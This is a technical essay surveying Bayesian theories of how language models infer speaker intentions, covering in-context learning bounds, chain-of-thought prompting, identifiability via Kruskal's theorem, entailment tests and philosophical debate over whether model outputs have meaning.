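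In the example of the airline's log, the model's accuracy can rise while its calibration gets worse. Suppose reinforcement learning gives the model one point whenever it names the service the traveller wanted, with no penalty for departing from the original model. After "Boston, please", the best policy is to write "list" every time, which raises the success rate from about 50% to 60%. The model is now as good a listener as the best clerk. But it also responds to "List the flights to Boston" with "list" every time, so we can no longer tell from its probabilities which message is ambiguous.

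## Prompts that contain examples or reasoning steps

A user can show a language model what to do by putting examples in the prompt. For instance, Jiao and colleagues preceded the unfinished text "Albert Einstein was" with statements that Tesla was an inventor, Newton a mathematician and Curie a chemist. After three professions, "physicist" is a much more probable continuation than "German". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt without changing its parameters.

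In the two-step model, the examples are messages from a speaker with one intention, which is the task. Suppose that "Albert Einstein was" alone gives posteriors of 0.6 for stating a nationality, 0.3 for stating a profession and 0.1 for describing a character, and that each example is ten times as probable if the speaker is stating professions as it is under either of the other intentions. Each example then multiplies the odds of "profession" by ten, so the posterior for "profession" rises from 0.3 to 0.81 after one example, 0.98 after two and 0.998 after three.

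The prior enters this calculation only once, however many examples there are.

### From infinitely many examples to a few

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is Bayesian inference of a hidden concept. They assumed that training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, with one concept behind each document. They showed that a model that fits the training text perfectly can infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt as the number of examples goes to infinity, even though a string of independent examples looks different from the training documents. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua gave bounds for a finite number of examples in 2023. Jiao and colleagues point out that both results assume a nearly perfect fit.

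Jiang drops the hidden Markov models and allows any distribution of messages. The prompt consists of an instruction x, m input-output pairs and a new input, all generated independently from the same intention θ*. If the language is unambiguous, the model's replies follow exactly the distribution q(y|new input, θ*) (Proposition 3). The examples add nothing in this case, because the instruction alone fixes the intention.

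Proposition 4, which covers ambiguous languages, is false. Its bound on the error is the product of the ambiguities of the instruction, the new input and all m examples, which is at most ε₀^(m+2) if ε₀ is the largest of them. The proof relies on the faulty product rule for independent messages, which counts the prior once per message.

The proposition fails for some lists of numbers. The example "2 → 4" fits both doubling and squaring. Suppose that 90% of the people who write such lists are doubling, 10% are squaring, and both groups choose their instructions and inputs in the same way. A prompt with an instruction, "2 → 4" three times and the new input 3 then contains five messages with an ambiguity of 0.1 each, so the error should be at most 0.1^5, or 0.00001. But the examples don't help to distinguish the two tasks, so a perfect model answers 6 with probability 0.9, whereas someone who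 is doubling always answers 6. The error is therefore 0.1, which is 10,000 times the supposed limit.

### How clear the examples must be

Jiao and colleagues include the prior in their Theorem 17. Apart from the error left over from training, their bound for a reply of r tokens is

rφ + (s × c × w)^m × ε(x).

Here ε(x) is the ambiguity of the query without examples, and c is the largest ratio between the priors of any two intentions. If the least clear example has ambiguity a, its odds against the task are a/(1 − a), and w is these odds divided by 1 − ε(x). The proof requires the division by 1 − ε(x) only once, not for every example, so the table below omits it. The terms φ and s allow for examples that influence each other slightly. If the examples don't influence each other, φ is 0 and s is 1.

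| Ambiguity of each example | Factor per example if c = 10 | Factor per example if c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 111 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The bound shrinks with more examples only if the factor is below 1, which requires an ambiguity below 1/(c + 1), or about 0.09 for c = 10 and 0.001 for c = 1,000. With c = 10 and an ambiguity of 0.05, eight examples reduce the term to 0.6% of its original size. With c = 1,000, eight examples at the same ambiguity make the bound larger and therefore useless.

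The threshold is this strict because it covers the worst case, in which the intended task is c times as common as the only alternative and the examples provide no evidence for either. The ambiguity then stays at 1/(c + 1), however many examples there are.

The threshold is far too strict for a rare task. Suppose the rival is 1,000 times as common as the intended task, and each example is ten times as probable under the intended task. After three examples the two tasks are about equally probable, so the ambiguity is still 0.5, but after five the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the intended task. If the rival were only ten times as common, three examples would give the same odds. A hundredfold increase in the imbalance therefore requires only two more examples, whereas Theorem 17 requires every example to be about 90 times clearer, because its bound contains c once per example when the prior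 should be counted only once.

If c is finite, the set of intentions must also be finite, because their probabilities sum to 1 and none is more than c times smaller than the largest.

#### Separating the examples

The theorem also assumes that, once the task is known, text before the delimiter between two examples has little effect on later tokens. Removing everything before the delimiter changes the logarithm of each later token's probability by at most φ. The factor s is e^(2nφ), where n is the maximum number of tokens in a document. If n is 1,000, s is about 7.4 when φ is 0.001 and about 485 million when φ is 0.01.

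Jiao and colleagues apply this factor once per example. Applying it once to all the examples together is enough, because the whole prompt has at most n tokens. The influence of earlier text then increases the number of examples needed, but the error still shrinks.

#### Examples that change the most probable reading

Theorem 17 compares the model's replies with those suited to the dominant intention of the query alone, and it assumes that every example has this dominant intention. It therefore does not cover the Einstein prompt with the probabilities above, where "nationality" is dominant until the examples make "profession" more probable. Yet examples are most useful when they change the dominant intention in this way. One can repair the theorem by measuring all ambiguities against the task the user intends. The odds against that task may then start above 1, but the rest of the proof still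 works.

### When each step has its own intention

Giving a model example questions and answers often doesn't help it solve problems that take several steps. Jiao and colleagues describe a problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt included one example question with only its final answer, a model replied that 27 apples were left, though the correct number is 9. Models do much better if the example also shows the intermediate calculations, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

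The intention now changes from message to message, since one step may multiply, the next subtract and the last state the result. Jiang analyses this for unambiguous languages. If the model goes straight from a question with intention θ₀ to a conclusion xₘ with intention θₘ, the probability of that conclusion is

q(θₘ|θ₀) × q(xₘ|θₘ).

If the prompt already contains the intermediate steps, the first factor becomes q(θₘ|θ₀, …, θₘ₋₁). Jiang argues that this factor is much larger than it would be without those steps, because writers often take the last small step to a conclusion but rarely jump to it directly from a hard question.

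This compares an unaided model with one that has been given all the correct steps. A model that writes the steps itself must get each of them right. Suppose its probability of reaching the conclusion directly is 0.001. If it writes four steps and gets each right with probability 0.9, it reaches the conclusion with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With ten steps at 0.5 each, the probability is about 0.001, no better than without the steps.

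#### A context that governs the chain

*Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) adds a second hidden variable, the context, above the intentions. A writer first draws a context, such as arithmetic or programming, and then an intention for the first message. Each later intention depends on the context and on all earlier intentions and messages, while the wording of each message depends only on that message's intention. The text ends when the writer reaches a special final intention.

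The model sees N worked examples from the same context as the new question x₀. If all contexts are equally common, the probability that it gives to any sequence of steps differs from the true probability for that context by at most

η × ρ^N, with η = 2ε(x₀)/[1 − ε(x₀)] and ρ = δ/(1 − δ).

Here δ is the largest ambiguity of any worked example and must be below one half. If δ is 0.2 and the question's ambiguity is 0.5, then ρ is 0.25 and η is 2, so the bound with four examples is about 0.008.

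Tutunov and colleagues define the ambiguity of a worked example as the probability that a reader is wrong about the context or any of the intentions. This makes long examples look worse than they are. If a reader has a 0.9 chance of identifying each of ten intentions, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten right is only 0.35. The ambiguity is then 0.65, and the theorem no longer applies. But the proof first derives the odds against the context alone, then replaces them with this larger quantity. Without the replacement, the reader only has to recognise the context, for example that the problem is arithmetic, and extra steps usually make that easier.

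If some contexts are more common than others, the bound is multiplied by γ^N, where γ is the largest ratio of the true context's prior to another's. This factor again counts the prior once per example. With γ = 10, the ambiguity of the worked examples must be below 1/11, the same threshold as in Theorem 17 with c = 10.

#### New combinations of familiar steps

Jiao and colleagues want to explain how a model can follow a chain of tasks that never occurred in its training text. They assume that each training document has a single task throughout, whereas a worked solution has a chain of L tasks. Apart from rφ and the error left over from training, the bound in their Theorem 26 is

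M × Δ + C × (s × c₁ × w)^(mK).

The number c₁ limits how much the priors of the possible chains and steps can differ, and w now comes from the least clear step. K is the smallest number of steps in which any two chains that could have produced the prompt differ. If the bracket is 0.1 and K is 2, three examples with reasoning steps reduce it to 0.1⁶, while three examples without steps reduce it to 0.1³. Jiao and colleagues regard this as the advantage of showing the reasoning.

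However, C also depends on the number of examples through the factor c₂^−(m+1), where c₂ is at most the highest probability that any task assigns to the exact wording of an example's question. If c₂ is 10⁻²⁰, each additional example multiplies C by 10²⁰, so with K = 2 the error shrinks only if the bracket is below 10⁻¹⁰. By Jiao and colleagues' formula, C approaches c₁c₂^−(m+1) as φ and the ambiguity vanish, not 1 as they state.

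The term MΔ is a bigger problem. Δ adds up the differences between how common each possible chain is in training text and how common it is among the reasoning problems. M is at least 1 divided by the probability of the prompt among those problems. A new chain θ* has a prior of zero in the training text, so Δ is at least as large as its prior among the reasoning problems. By Bayes' rule,

MΔ ≥ (posterior of θ* given the prompt) / (probability of the prompt given θ*).

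If the worked examples give θ* a posterior of 0.99, and someone following θ* would write this exact prompt with probability 10⁻³⁰, MΔ is at least 0.99 × 10³⁰. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is true but gives no information about new chains, which it was meant to explain. The accounts by Jiang and by Tutunov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the training text already contains step-by-step arguments.

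### What each proof assumes

| Result | Fit to the training text | Examples | Priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3, Jiang | perfect | independent, with one shared intention and no ambiguity | no condition needed |
| Proposition 4, Jiang | perfect | independent, with one shared intention | no condition, so the result fails |
| Theorem 17, Jiao and colleagues | imperfect, with an error term | same dominant intention as the query, and delimiters that nearly erase earlier text | differ by at most a factor of c |
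| Tutunov and colleagues | perfect | independent, with one shared context | equal, or a factor of γ per example |
| Theorem 26, Jiao and colleagues | imperfect, with an error term | chains that differ in at least K steps, questions with a probability of at least c₂, and the same kind of delimiters | differ by at most a factor of c₁, and similar in training and reasoning |

All these results assume that the examples share one task, context or chain. A model has to infer this too, because successive messages in ordinary text often have different intentions. In Jiang's artificial languages, for instance, the intention stays the same from one message to the next only half the time, so five successive messages share an intention with probability 1/16.

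### Examples with wrong labels

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that examples with wrong labels often did little harm. According to Tutunov and colleagues' summary, models classified texts satisfactorily without correct examples. It mattered more that the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

This is surprising if, as Jiang assumes, an example's output is nearly certain given its input and the task, because a single wrong label should then count heavily against the task. But the input and the format are also evidence about the task. Suppose a list of film reviews is 100 times as probable under a sentiment task as under some unrelated task, and a wrong label has a probability of 0.05 under the sentiment task and 0.5 under the unrelated one. A review with a wrong label still favours the sentiment task by 100 × 0.1, or 10 to 1.

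It is harder to explain why the model does not conclude that the labels are random. A writer who labels reviews at random produces the same reviews in the same format, but gives each label with probability 0.5. With eight correct and eight wrong labels, the evidence favours random labelling by about 590,000 to 1. An ideal listener should therefore stop trusting the labels unless people who label at random are even rarer than that. They may well be that rare in ordinary text, but nobody has measured this prior. Min and colleagues' finding doesn't refute the Bayesian account, but it gives the account little support if the priors can be chosen afterwards.

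### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that does not depend on the prior. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian listener's predictions must satisfy

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k.

The martingale property requires that a model's prediction stay the same on average when the model generates further data and adds them to its prompt, since the generated data contain no new information.

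For example, a listener who considers all biases of a coin equally likely and sees one head predicts another head with probability 2/3. Suppose the listener then invents the next toss. With probability 2/3 it is a head, and the prediction for the toss after it rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 it is a tail, and the prediction falls to 1/2. The average prediction is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before the invented toss.

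Falck and colleagues gave language models coin tosses, normally distributed numbers, or short descriptions of patients with and without a symptom and a disease. They let each model continue the data many times and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

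After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when they generated 100 more. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the patient descriptions, also failed that test.

The researchers also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias fell as they saw more tosses. It fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian model. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tosses.

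#### What a failed test rules out

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They use Bruno de Finetti's theorem that if a model gives a sequence the same probability in any order, it predicts as if it were inferring a hidden θ and treating the data as independent draws given θ. A model that violates the martingale property cannot be predicting this way. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that, conversely, if a model satisfies the property, a hidden variable accounts for its uncertainty, even if nobody built one into the model.

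A perfect Bayesian listener can still fail the test if the source changes over time. In Jiang's unambiguous artificial language, after a message with the first intention, the next message has the same intention with probability 0.5, but the message two places later has it with probability only 0.25. The listener's predictions therefore depend on how far ahead the predicted message is. So the failures are evidence against the idea that models treat a list of data as independent draws from one source. Proposition 4 depends on that idea, and Theorem 17 depends on something close to it. Models may still infer a more complicated hidden variable that allows the source to change.

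The data were also simple and artificial, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, and the models date from 2023 or earlier.

#### Later results

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also used biased coins, but studied how predictions change as the prompt includes more tosses. Models often began with a biased prior, then updated broadly in line with Bayes' rule. Most deviations came from the prior rather than the updates. The tosses also affected predictions more than explicit statements in the prompt about the coin's bias did.

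A bad prior cannot explain why models fail the martingale test, because a Bayesian listener passes it with any prior. But the two studies are compatible, because Gupta and colleagues examined how models respond to data they receive, while Falck and colleagues examined how models respond to data they generate, where small errors can build up. For example, a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 tosses.

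*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without a reasoning mode could not reliably calculate even simple posteriors from information in the prompt. Beliefs they stated in separate conversations often contradicted each other, though the stronger models were mostly consistent within one conversation. With reasoning switched on, all models did much better at a game of twenty questions, and modern reasoning models came close to the exact posterior however much evidence they had. They wrote out the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

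This shows that a model can calculate a posterior in writing. But Jiang's theory is that next-token probabilities already behave like the result of such a calculation, without any written working. The poor results without reasoning count against that theory, at least for problems with probabilities given in words.

### Models trained to reason at length

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The theorems above do not cover these models well, because models trained this way no longer approximate the distribution of text.

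Suppose a correct solution to an unambiguous question has a probability of 0.01 in ordinary text, and the reward multiplies its weight by 1,000. Its probability rises to 10/(10 + 0.99), or about 0.91. This improvement does not come from inferring an intention, because the question was already unambiguous.

Such models also need no worked examples, because they write their own steps. Without examples (N = 0), Tutunov and colleagues' bound depends only on the ambiguity of the question, and they exclude prompts that only ask a model to think step by step. Theorem 26 also has a problem with long replies, because its term rφ grows with every token. With φ = 0.001, a chain of 10,000 tokens gives rφ = 10, which is too large to be a useful limit because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

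The steps a model writes for itself also add no new evidence about the user, because they depend on the user's intention only through the prompt. By the martingale property, they therefore leave an ideal listener's posteriors unchanged on average. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to check a model's reasoning by measuring whether the model's initial belief predicts how that belief changes. If the model systematically becomes more confident in its initial belief, its reasoning is entrenching that belief.

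Written steps do provide more computation. Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for a class of arithmetic problems, a transformer that must answer without writing out steps has to grow in size faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If it can write out the steps, a transformer of constant depth is enough. Jiao and colleagues object that this neglects uncertainty about the task, and they think the main role of written steps is to remove it. Their apple problem is a poor example of this, because nobody is likely to misunderstand the question, and the model that answered 27 got the arithmetic wrong.

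## Whether text alone determines the intentions behind it

In Jiang's theory, an ideal language model assigns every text its true probability. For travellers at the airline's desk, it would assign a probability of 0.40 to "Boston, please" and 0.36, 0.15 and 0.09 to the three explicit sentences. These four numbers do not determine what the travellers want, or even how many different things they want.

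### Different intentions behind the same messages

All of the following models produce exactly these message probabilities:

| Intentions | Priors | How speakers choose a message | Lowest error rate for a listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (list, buy, cancel) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | the short message or their own explicit sentence | 0.16 |
| One | 1 | any of the four, with the probabilities above | 0 |
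| Four | 0.40, 0.36, 0.15, 0.09 | each intention always has the same message | 0 |
| Ten | 0.1 each | any of the four, with the probabilities above, whatever the intention | 0.90 |

A perfect predictor of single messages therefore cannot tell whether the language is unambiguous or leaves the best listener wrong 90% of the time.

A model with only one intention, or with one intention per message, can fit any distribution of messages, so every language, including English, fits some unambiguous model. Jiang's equality between a language model's replies and those suited to the speaker's intention then holds trivially, because if every message has its own intention, the replies suited to that intention are the replies that usually follow the message. Jiang's conclusion that the language model identifies the speaker's true intention follows only if the set Θ contains the intentions that speakers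 really have, and the probabilities of single messages cannot establish that.

A language model's internal states cannot supply information about a speaker's intention that the text lacks. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformers give different input texts different internal states, and they reconstruct the exact text from those states. But if two travellers both say "Boston, please" and want different things, the model's internal state is the same for both.

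### What several messages from one speaker reveal

Suppose each traveller speaks twice, with the same intention but choosing the words independently each time. The probability of hearing "Boston, please" both times is 0.16 in the models with one or ten intentions, 0.172 in the model with three, and 0.40 in the model with four. Pairs of messages can therefore rule out some models. But no number of messages can distinguish the model with one intention from the model with ten, because all ten intentions produce messages with the same probabilities.

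Two messages from each speaker are not enough in general to determine the intentions behind them. Suppose that in one model, half of all speakers answer "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the other half do so 30% of the time. In a second model, 20% of speakers answer "yes" 90% of the time and the other 80% do so 40% of the time. Under both models, a speaker who answers twice gives two yeses or two noes with probability 0.29 each, and one of each with probability 0.42. Yet a listener who hears one answer and guesses the speaker's group is wrong at least 30% of the time under the first model and at least 20% under the second.

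Pairs of answers cannot determine the model's three unknowns, which are the size of one group and the two rates of "yes", because they give only two independent numbers. A third answer gives a third number, the probability of three yeses, which is 0.185 under one model and 0.197 under the other.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, generalise this with a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Suppose there are r intentions and each speaker produces three messages, independently given the intention. For each of the three messages, write the r message distributions as the rows of a table. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If

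I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

the probabilities of the triples determine all the priors and message distributions, up to relabelling of the intentions. In the airline example, r is 3 and each table has rank 3, because every intention has an explicit sentence that the others lack. The sum is 9 and the condition requires 8. (Because of these explicit sentences, pairs would already be enough here for someone who knew that there were three intentions.)

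The same theorem applies to more messages if one bundles them into three groups. If there are r intentions and each message has κ possible forms, 2⌈log_κ r⌉ + 1 messages are enough for almost all values of the probabilities (the brackets mean rounding up). For 1,000 intentions, that is 21 yes-or-no answers, or five messages with 40 possible forms each.

The speaker's intention may also change between messages. In Jiang's unambiguous artificial language, any three consecutive messages are independent given the intention behind the middle one. Their Kruskal ranks are 5, 6 and 5, which add up to 16, more than the 14 required for six intentions. Someone who knew that there were six intentions could therefore recover the language's message distributions from text alone.

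#### What one has to assume

Allman and colleagues assume that the number of intentions is known and call this assumption crucial to their approach. Without a limit on the number, every possible text could have its own intention. The messages would then be trivially independent given the intention, because the intention would fix all of them, and the model would fit any text.

The message distributions also have to differ between intentions. If travellers who want morning flights and those who want evening flights choose their words in the same way, text can reveal only their combined prior. The theorem does not determine the labels, so text can show that there are three groups of travellers but not which group wants to buy a ticket.

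### Recovering concepts from a model's internal states

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, study what training on text does to a model's internal states. They assume that hidden concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, produce both the context x and the next token y, and that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. The model turns the context into a vector f(x) and gives each token a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where g(y) is the token's own vector. Their theorem is that

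f(x) ≈ A log p(c|x) + b,

where log p(c|x) is the list of the logarithms of all the posteriors, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector.

The theorem assumes a perfect fit to the text, sufficiently varied token vectors and an ambiguity close to zero. It also assumes that individual tokens reveal very little about the concepts, and this condition becomes stricter as the ambiguity falls. It keeps the error small, but it makes the quantity that the formula describes small as well. To see this, take two equally common concepts and two possible next tokens. The first token has a probability of 0.505 under one concept and 0.495 under the other. The table compares the true logarithm of the ratio between the two token probabilities with the value from the formula:

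| Posterior of the first concept | True value | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0040 | 0.0041 |
| 0.9 | 0.0160 | 0.0220 |
| 0.999 | 0.0200 | 0.0691 |

The formula works well when the context is ambiguous but badly when it is clear, and the theorem is about clear contexts. The true value levels off as the posterior approaches 1, because even certainty about the concept changes the next token's probability only slightly. The logarithm in the formula keeps growing, so the relative error has no upper limit.

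A weaker claim still holds, that a simple linear rule can sort contexts by concept, because the true value rises with the posterior. Experiments by Liu and colleagues support this. For 27 two-valued concepts, the direction in which a model's state changes with the concept roughly matched the direction a trained classifier uses to detect it.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove a similar theorem for separate concepts, assuming that the conditional entropy of the concepts given the context is close to zero. Both theorems therefore assume that text is nearly unambiguous, so neither can show how ambiguous it is. Liu, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many decompositions fit the same internal states, and they narrow the choice by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any context. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points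 out that the internal states themselves can also vary without changing a perfect predictor's token probabilities.

### Reading entailment from text probabilities

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because the text does not contain the speaker's intent. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When one islander asks for help fending off a bear, the octopus does not know what to suggest, because it has never connected the words with the things they refer to.

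In 2021, William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues studied a formal version of the problem in which a learner has access to statements that two expressions are equal, such as the assertions in computer code. These statements are enough to reproduce the relations of meaning in a language where each expression has the same value in every context. If an expression's value depends on context, as a variable's does, the task can be impossible for any algorithm.

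*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion by making assumptions about speakers. The hidden variable is what the speaker believes rather than wants. In the simplest case, speakers pick at random among the sentences they believe. Sentence x then entails sentence y, meaning that y is true whenever x is, exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as "x x".

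Suppose speakers are equally likely to have no cat, one cat or two, and can say "I have no cat", "I have a cat" or "I have two cats", where "a cat" means at least one. If they choose at random among the true sentences, "I have two cats. I have a cat." has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. "I have two cats" said twice has the same probability, as it should, because having two cats entails having one. Having a cat doesn't entail having two, and here the probabilities differ. "I have a cat. I have two cats." has a probability of 1/12, while "I have a cat" said twice has a probability of 5/12.

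#### Informative speakers

Real speakers prefer sentences that tell the listener something new. For speakers who weigh information against effort, much as in the rational speech act model, the 2022 paper's test is

p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The idea is that if x entails y, saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

The equation holds whenever x entails y, but it can also hold when x does not entail y. Suppose half of all speakers have a cat and half have a dog, all sentences take the same effort, and information counts as much as effort. After "I have a pet", cat owners are twice as likely to add "I have a cat" as to stop, because adding it halves the listener's options. Dog owners never add it. Overall, speakers who have said "I have a pet" are therefore as likely to add "I have a cat" as to stop. Speakers who have already said "I have a cat"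 are also as likely to repeat it as to stop, so by this test, having a pet would wrongly count as entailing having a cat. The published proof excludes such cases only by requiring that a true sentence never add information, which defeats the purpose of modelling informative speakers.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions an erratum to the theorem, under which the test can also give a false positive if y nearly contradicts x. The pet example is a different kind of false positive, because the two sentences are compatible for half of the speakers.

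The 2022 paper also has a more general theorem. Any relation of meaning can be read off an ideal model if languages that differ in that relation always differ in the probability of some text. This condition assumes away the problem in the airline example, where different models produced the same probabilities. The theorem gives no method for reading off the relation.

Counting texts would also take too much data. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that the test needs about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, to compare four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to compare ten-word sentences.

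#### The test on real models

A trained model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen. Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the test to several model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and better language models were generally more accurate. But sentences entailed by the previous ones were more probable, whereas the theory predicts they should be less probable. Only some constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or", fitted the prediction better.

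This is probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In books, news and online reviews, between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sentences the researchers examined followed logically from the five before them. They estimated that the share would be below 0.005% if speakers avoided redundancy. Of the redundant sentences, 36% were summaries or conclusions and 44% repeated a point, often for emphasis, as when a reviewer who had complained about finding a lemon in a beer added "Not an orange- a lemon."

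The models' probabilities clearly contain information about entailment, but someone who used the theory of informative speakers to extract it would have got most of the answers backwards. The researchers found the right direction only because people had already labelled the sentence pairs. As with Kruskal's theorem, what one can learn from text depends on what one assumes about its writers.

### Whether a model's own words have meaning

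The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what language models produce has no meaning. They reason that words need a speaker's intentions to have a literal meaning, and that language models lack such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal, when what is stuck there is a baseball bat. Her listeners can see this and take her to mean the baseball bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must matter to what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages. A speaker needs some attitude, even an implicit one, that connects the words with the conventions of one language.

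To support the second premise, they point out that models train only to predict tokens, which often do not correspond to words. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the vector that enters the network. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, giving the two uses different vectors.

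Other philosophers and linguists have offered ways for a model's words to have meaning without such intentions:

| Proposal | Hattiangadi and Schoubye's answer |
|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen: words keep the reference they have in the community from which a speaker learned them. A student who knows only a false claim about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him. | The student must intend to use the name as others do. Someone who gives the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor. |
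| Cappelen and Dever: a name refers to the main cause of the information associated with it. | "Muhammad" has many bearers, so a model might refer to a famous boxer when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. |
| Piantadosi and Hill: some words, such as "and", get their meaning from their role in reasoning. | An electrical circuit can follow the same rules as "and" without expressing anything. |
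| Lederman and Mahowald: outputs inherit meaning from the training text, much as a photocopy does from the original. | A photocopier preserves the meaning of a particular text, whereas a model would produce the same outputs if all the words in its training text had meant something else. |

In the relabelling problem, every English word has a different meaning but people write exactly the same texts. Training would produce the same model, so statistics alone do not fix what words refer to. This does not refute Mandelkern and Linzen, because they appeal to the history of the words, which would be different. They disagree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about whether this history is enough for a model's words to refer without an intention to follow it, and whether a model could have such an intention.

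The second premise is also partly empirical. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond systematically to things in the world, and implicit intentions as connections from such units to behaviour. The fact that a model is trained to predict tokens doesn't rule these out, because the training objective doesn't determine which internal states the model develops to meet it.

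Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a language model's outputs. On their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and choose the most informative interpretation. If a model answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat", readers naturally think of the animal.

### Tracking an intention, knowing what it refers to and having one

A listener can track a speaker's intention, know what in the world that intention is about, or have intentions of its own. Each of these abilities is possible without the others, but people in this dispute often treat them as one.

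A ticket machine with separate buttons for listing, buying and cancelling tickets tracks its users' intentions almost perfectly, though it has no intentions itself and no knowledge of Boston. By contrast, a student who has just read about Peano has an intention and may refer to him, even though she couldn't tell him apart from other mathematicians.

The two-step model describes tracking, which a system can do without the right labels. For example, it can respond differently to three groups of travellers without having a name for any of them. The theorems on several messages show when text can reveal such groups.

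Knowing what an intention refers to requires a connection between the groups and the world, and the relabelling problem shows that the statistics of text do not determine this connection. Other data can supply it. The airline's records connect requests with actual tickets, and many current models learn from images as well as text. Bender and Koller's argument is about systems that have only form, so it does not apply to these models without further premises.

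Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion depends on whether a model has intentions of its own. Even if they are right that it has none, the model could still serve travellers as well as the best clerk, because it would only have to guess correctly what they want, which doesn't require meaning anything by the guess.

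## How ambiguous real messages are, and how well models read them

Almost any language meets Jiang's condition with some ε below 1, so the useful question is whether ε is small for most real messages. One could measure this by asking speakers what they mean, having listeners guess, and comparing the answers. The average ambiguity is the lowest error rate any listener can achieve, so if listeners who knew the context guessed wrong 3% of the time, it would be at most 0.03. The main evidence on people comes from other kinds of measurement.

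### How often conversation stops for repair

Listeners who don't hear or understand something can say "Huh?" or "Who?" to get the speaker to fix the problem, which linguists call repair. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied informal conversations between friends and relatives in 12 languages from 8 language families. In 48.5 hours of recordings, they counted 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem, or about one every 1.4 minutes. They give no rate per message, but if a conversation had 20 turns a minute, listeners would signal a problem after about 3.5% of turns.

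The true average ambiguity could be higher or lower than this. The count includes trouble with hearing. With background noise, listeners had a 78% chance of using an open request such as "Huh?" instead of a more specific one, compared with 39% without it. The count also includes cases where listeners already have a good guess and only want to confirm it, for example by asking "She had a boy?" The question and reply together were on average about as long as the turn they repaired, so checking takes little effort and can be worthwhile even when ambiguity is low. But the count leaves out misunderstandings that nobody notices and doubts that listeners keep to themselves.

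Repair may also fail. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, people on that site often start repairs without completing them.

### Word senses and what sentences imply

In ordinary text, some senses of a word are much more common than others. In 2017, Alessandro Raganato and colleagues compared methods of identifying word senses on five standard collections of labelled text. Always choosing the sense most frequent in a separate training text was right about 65% of the time. If the sense of a word were the speaker's whole intention and the listener heard only that word, the average ambiguity would be at most about 0.35.

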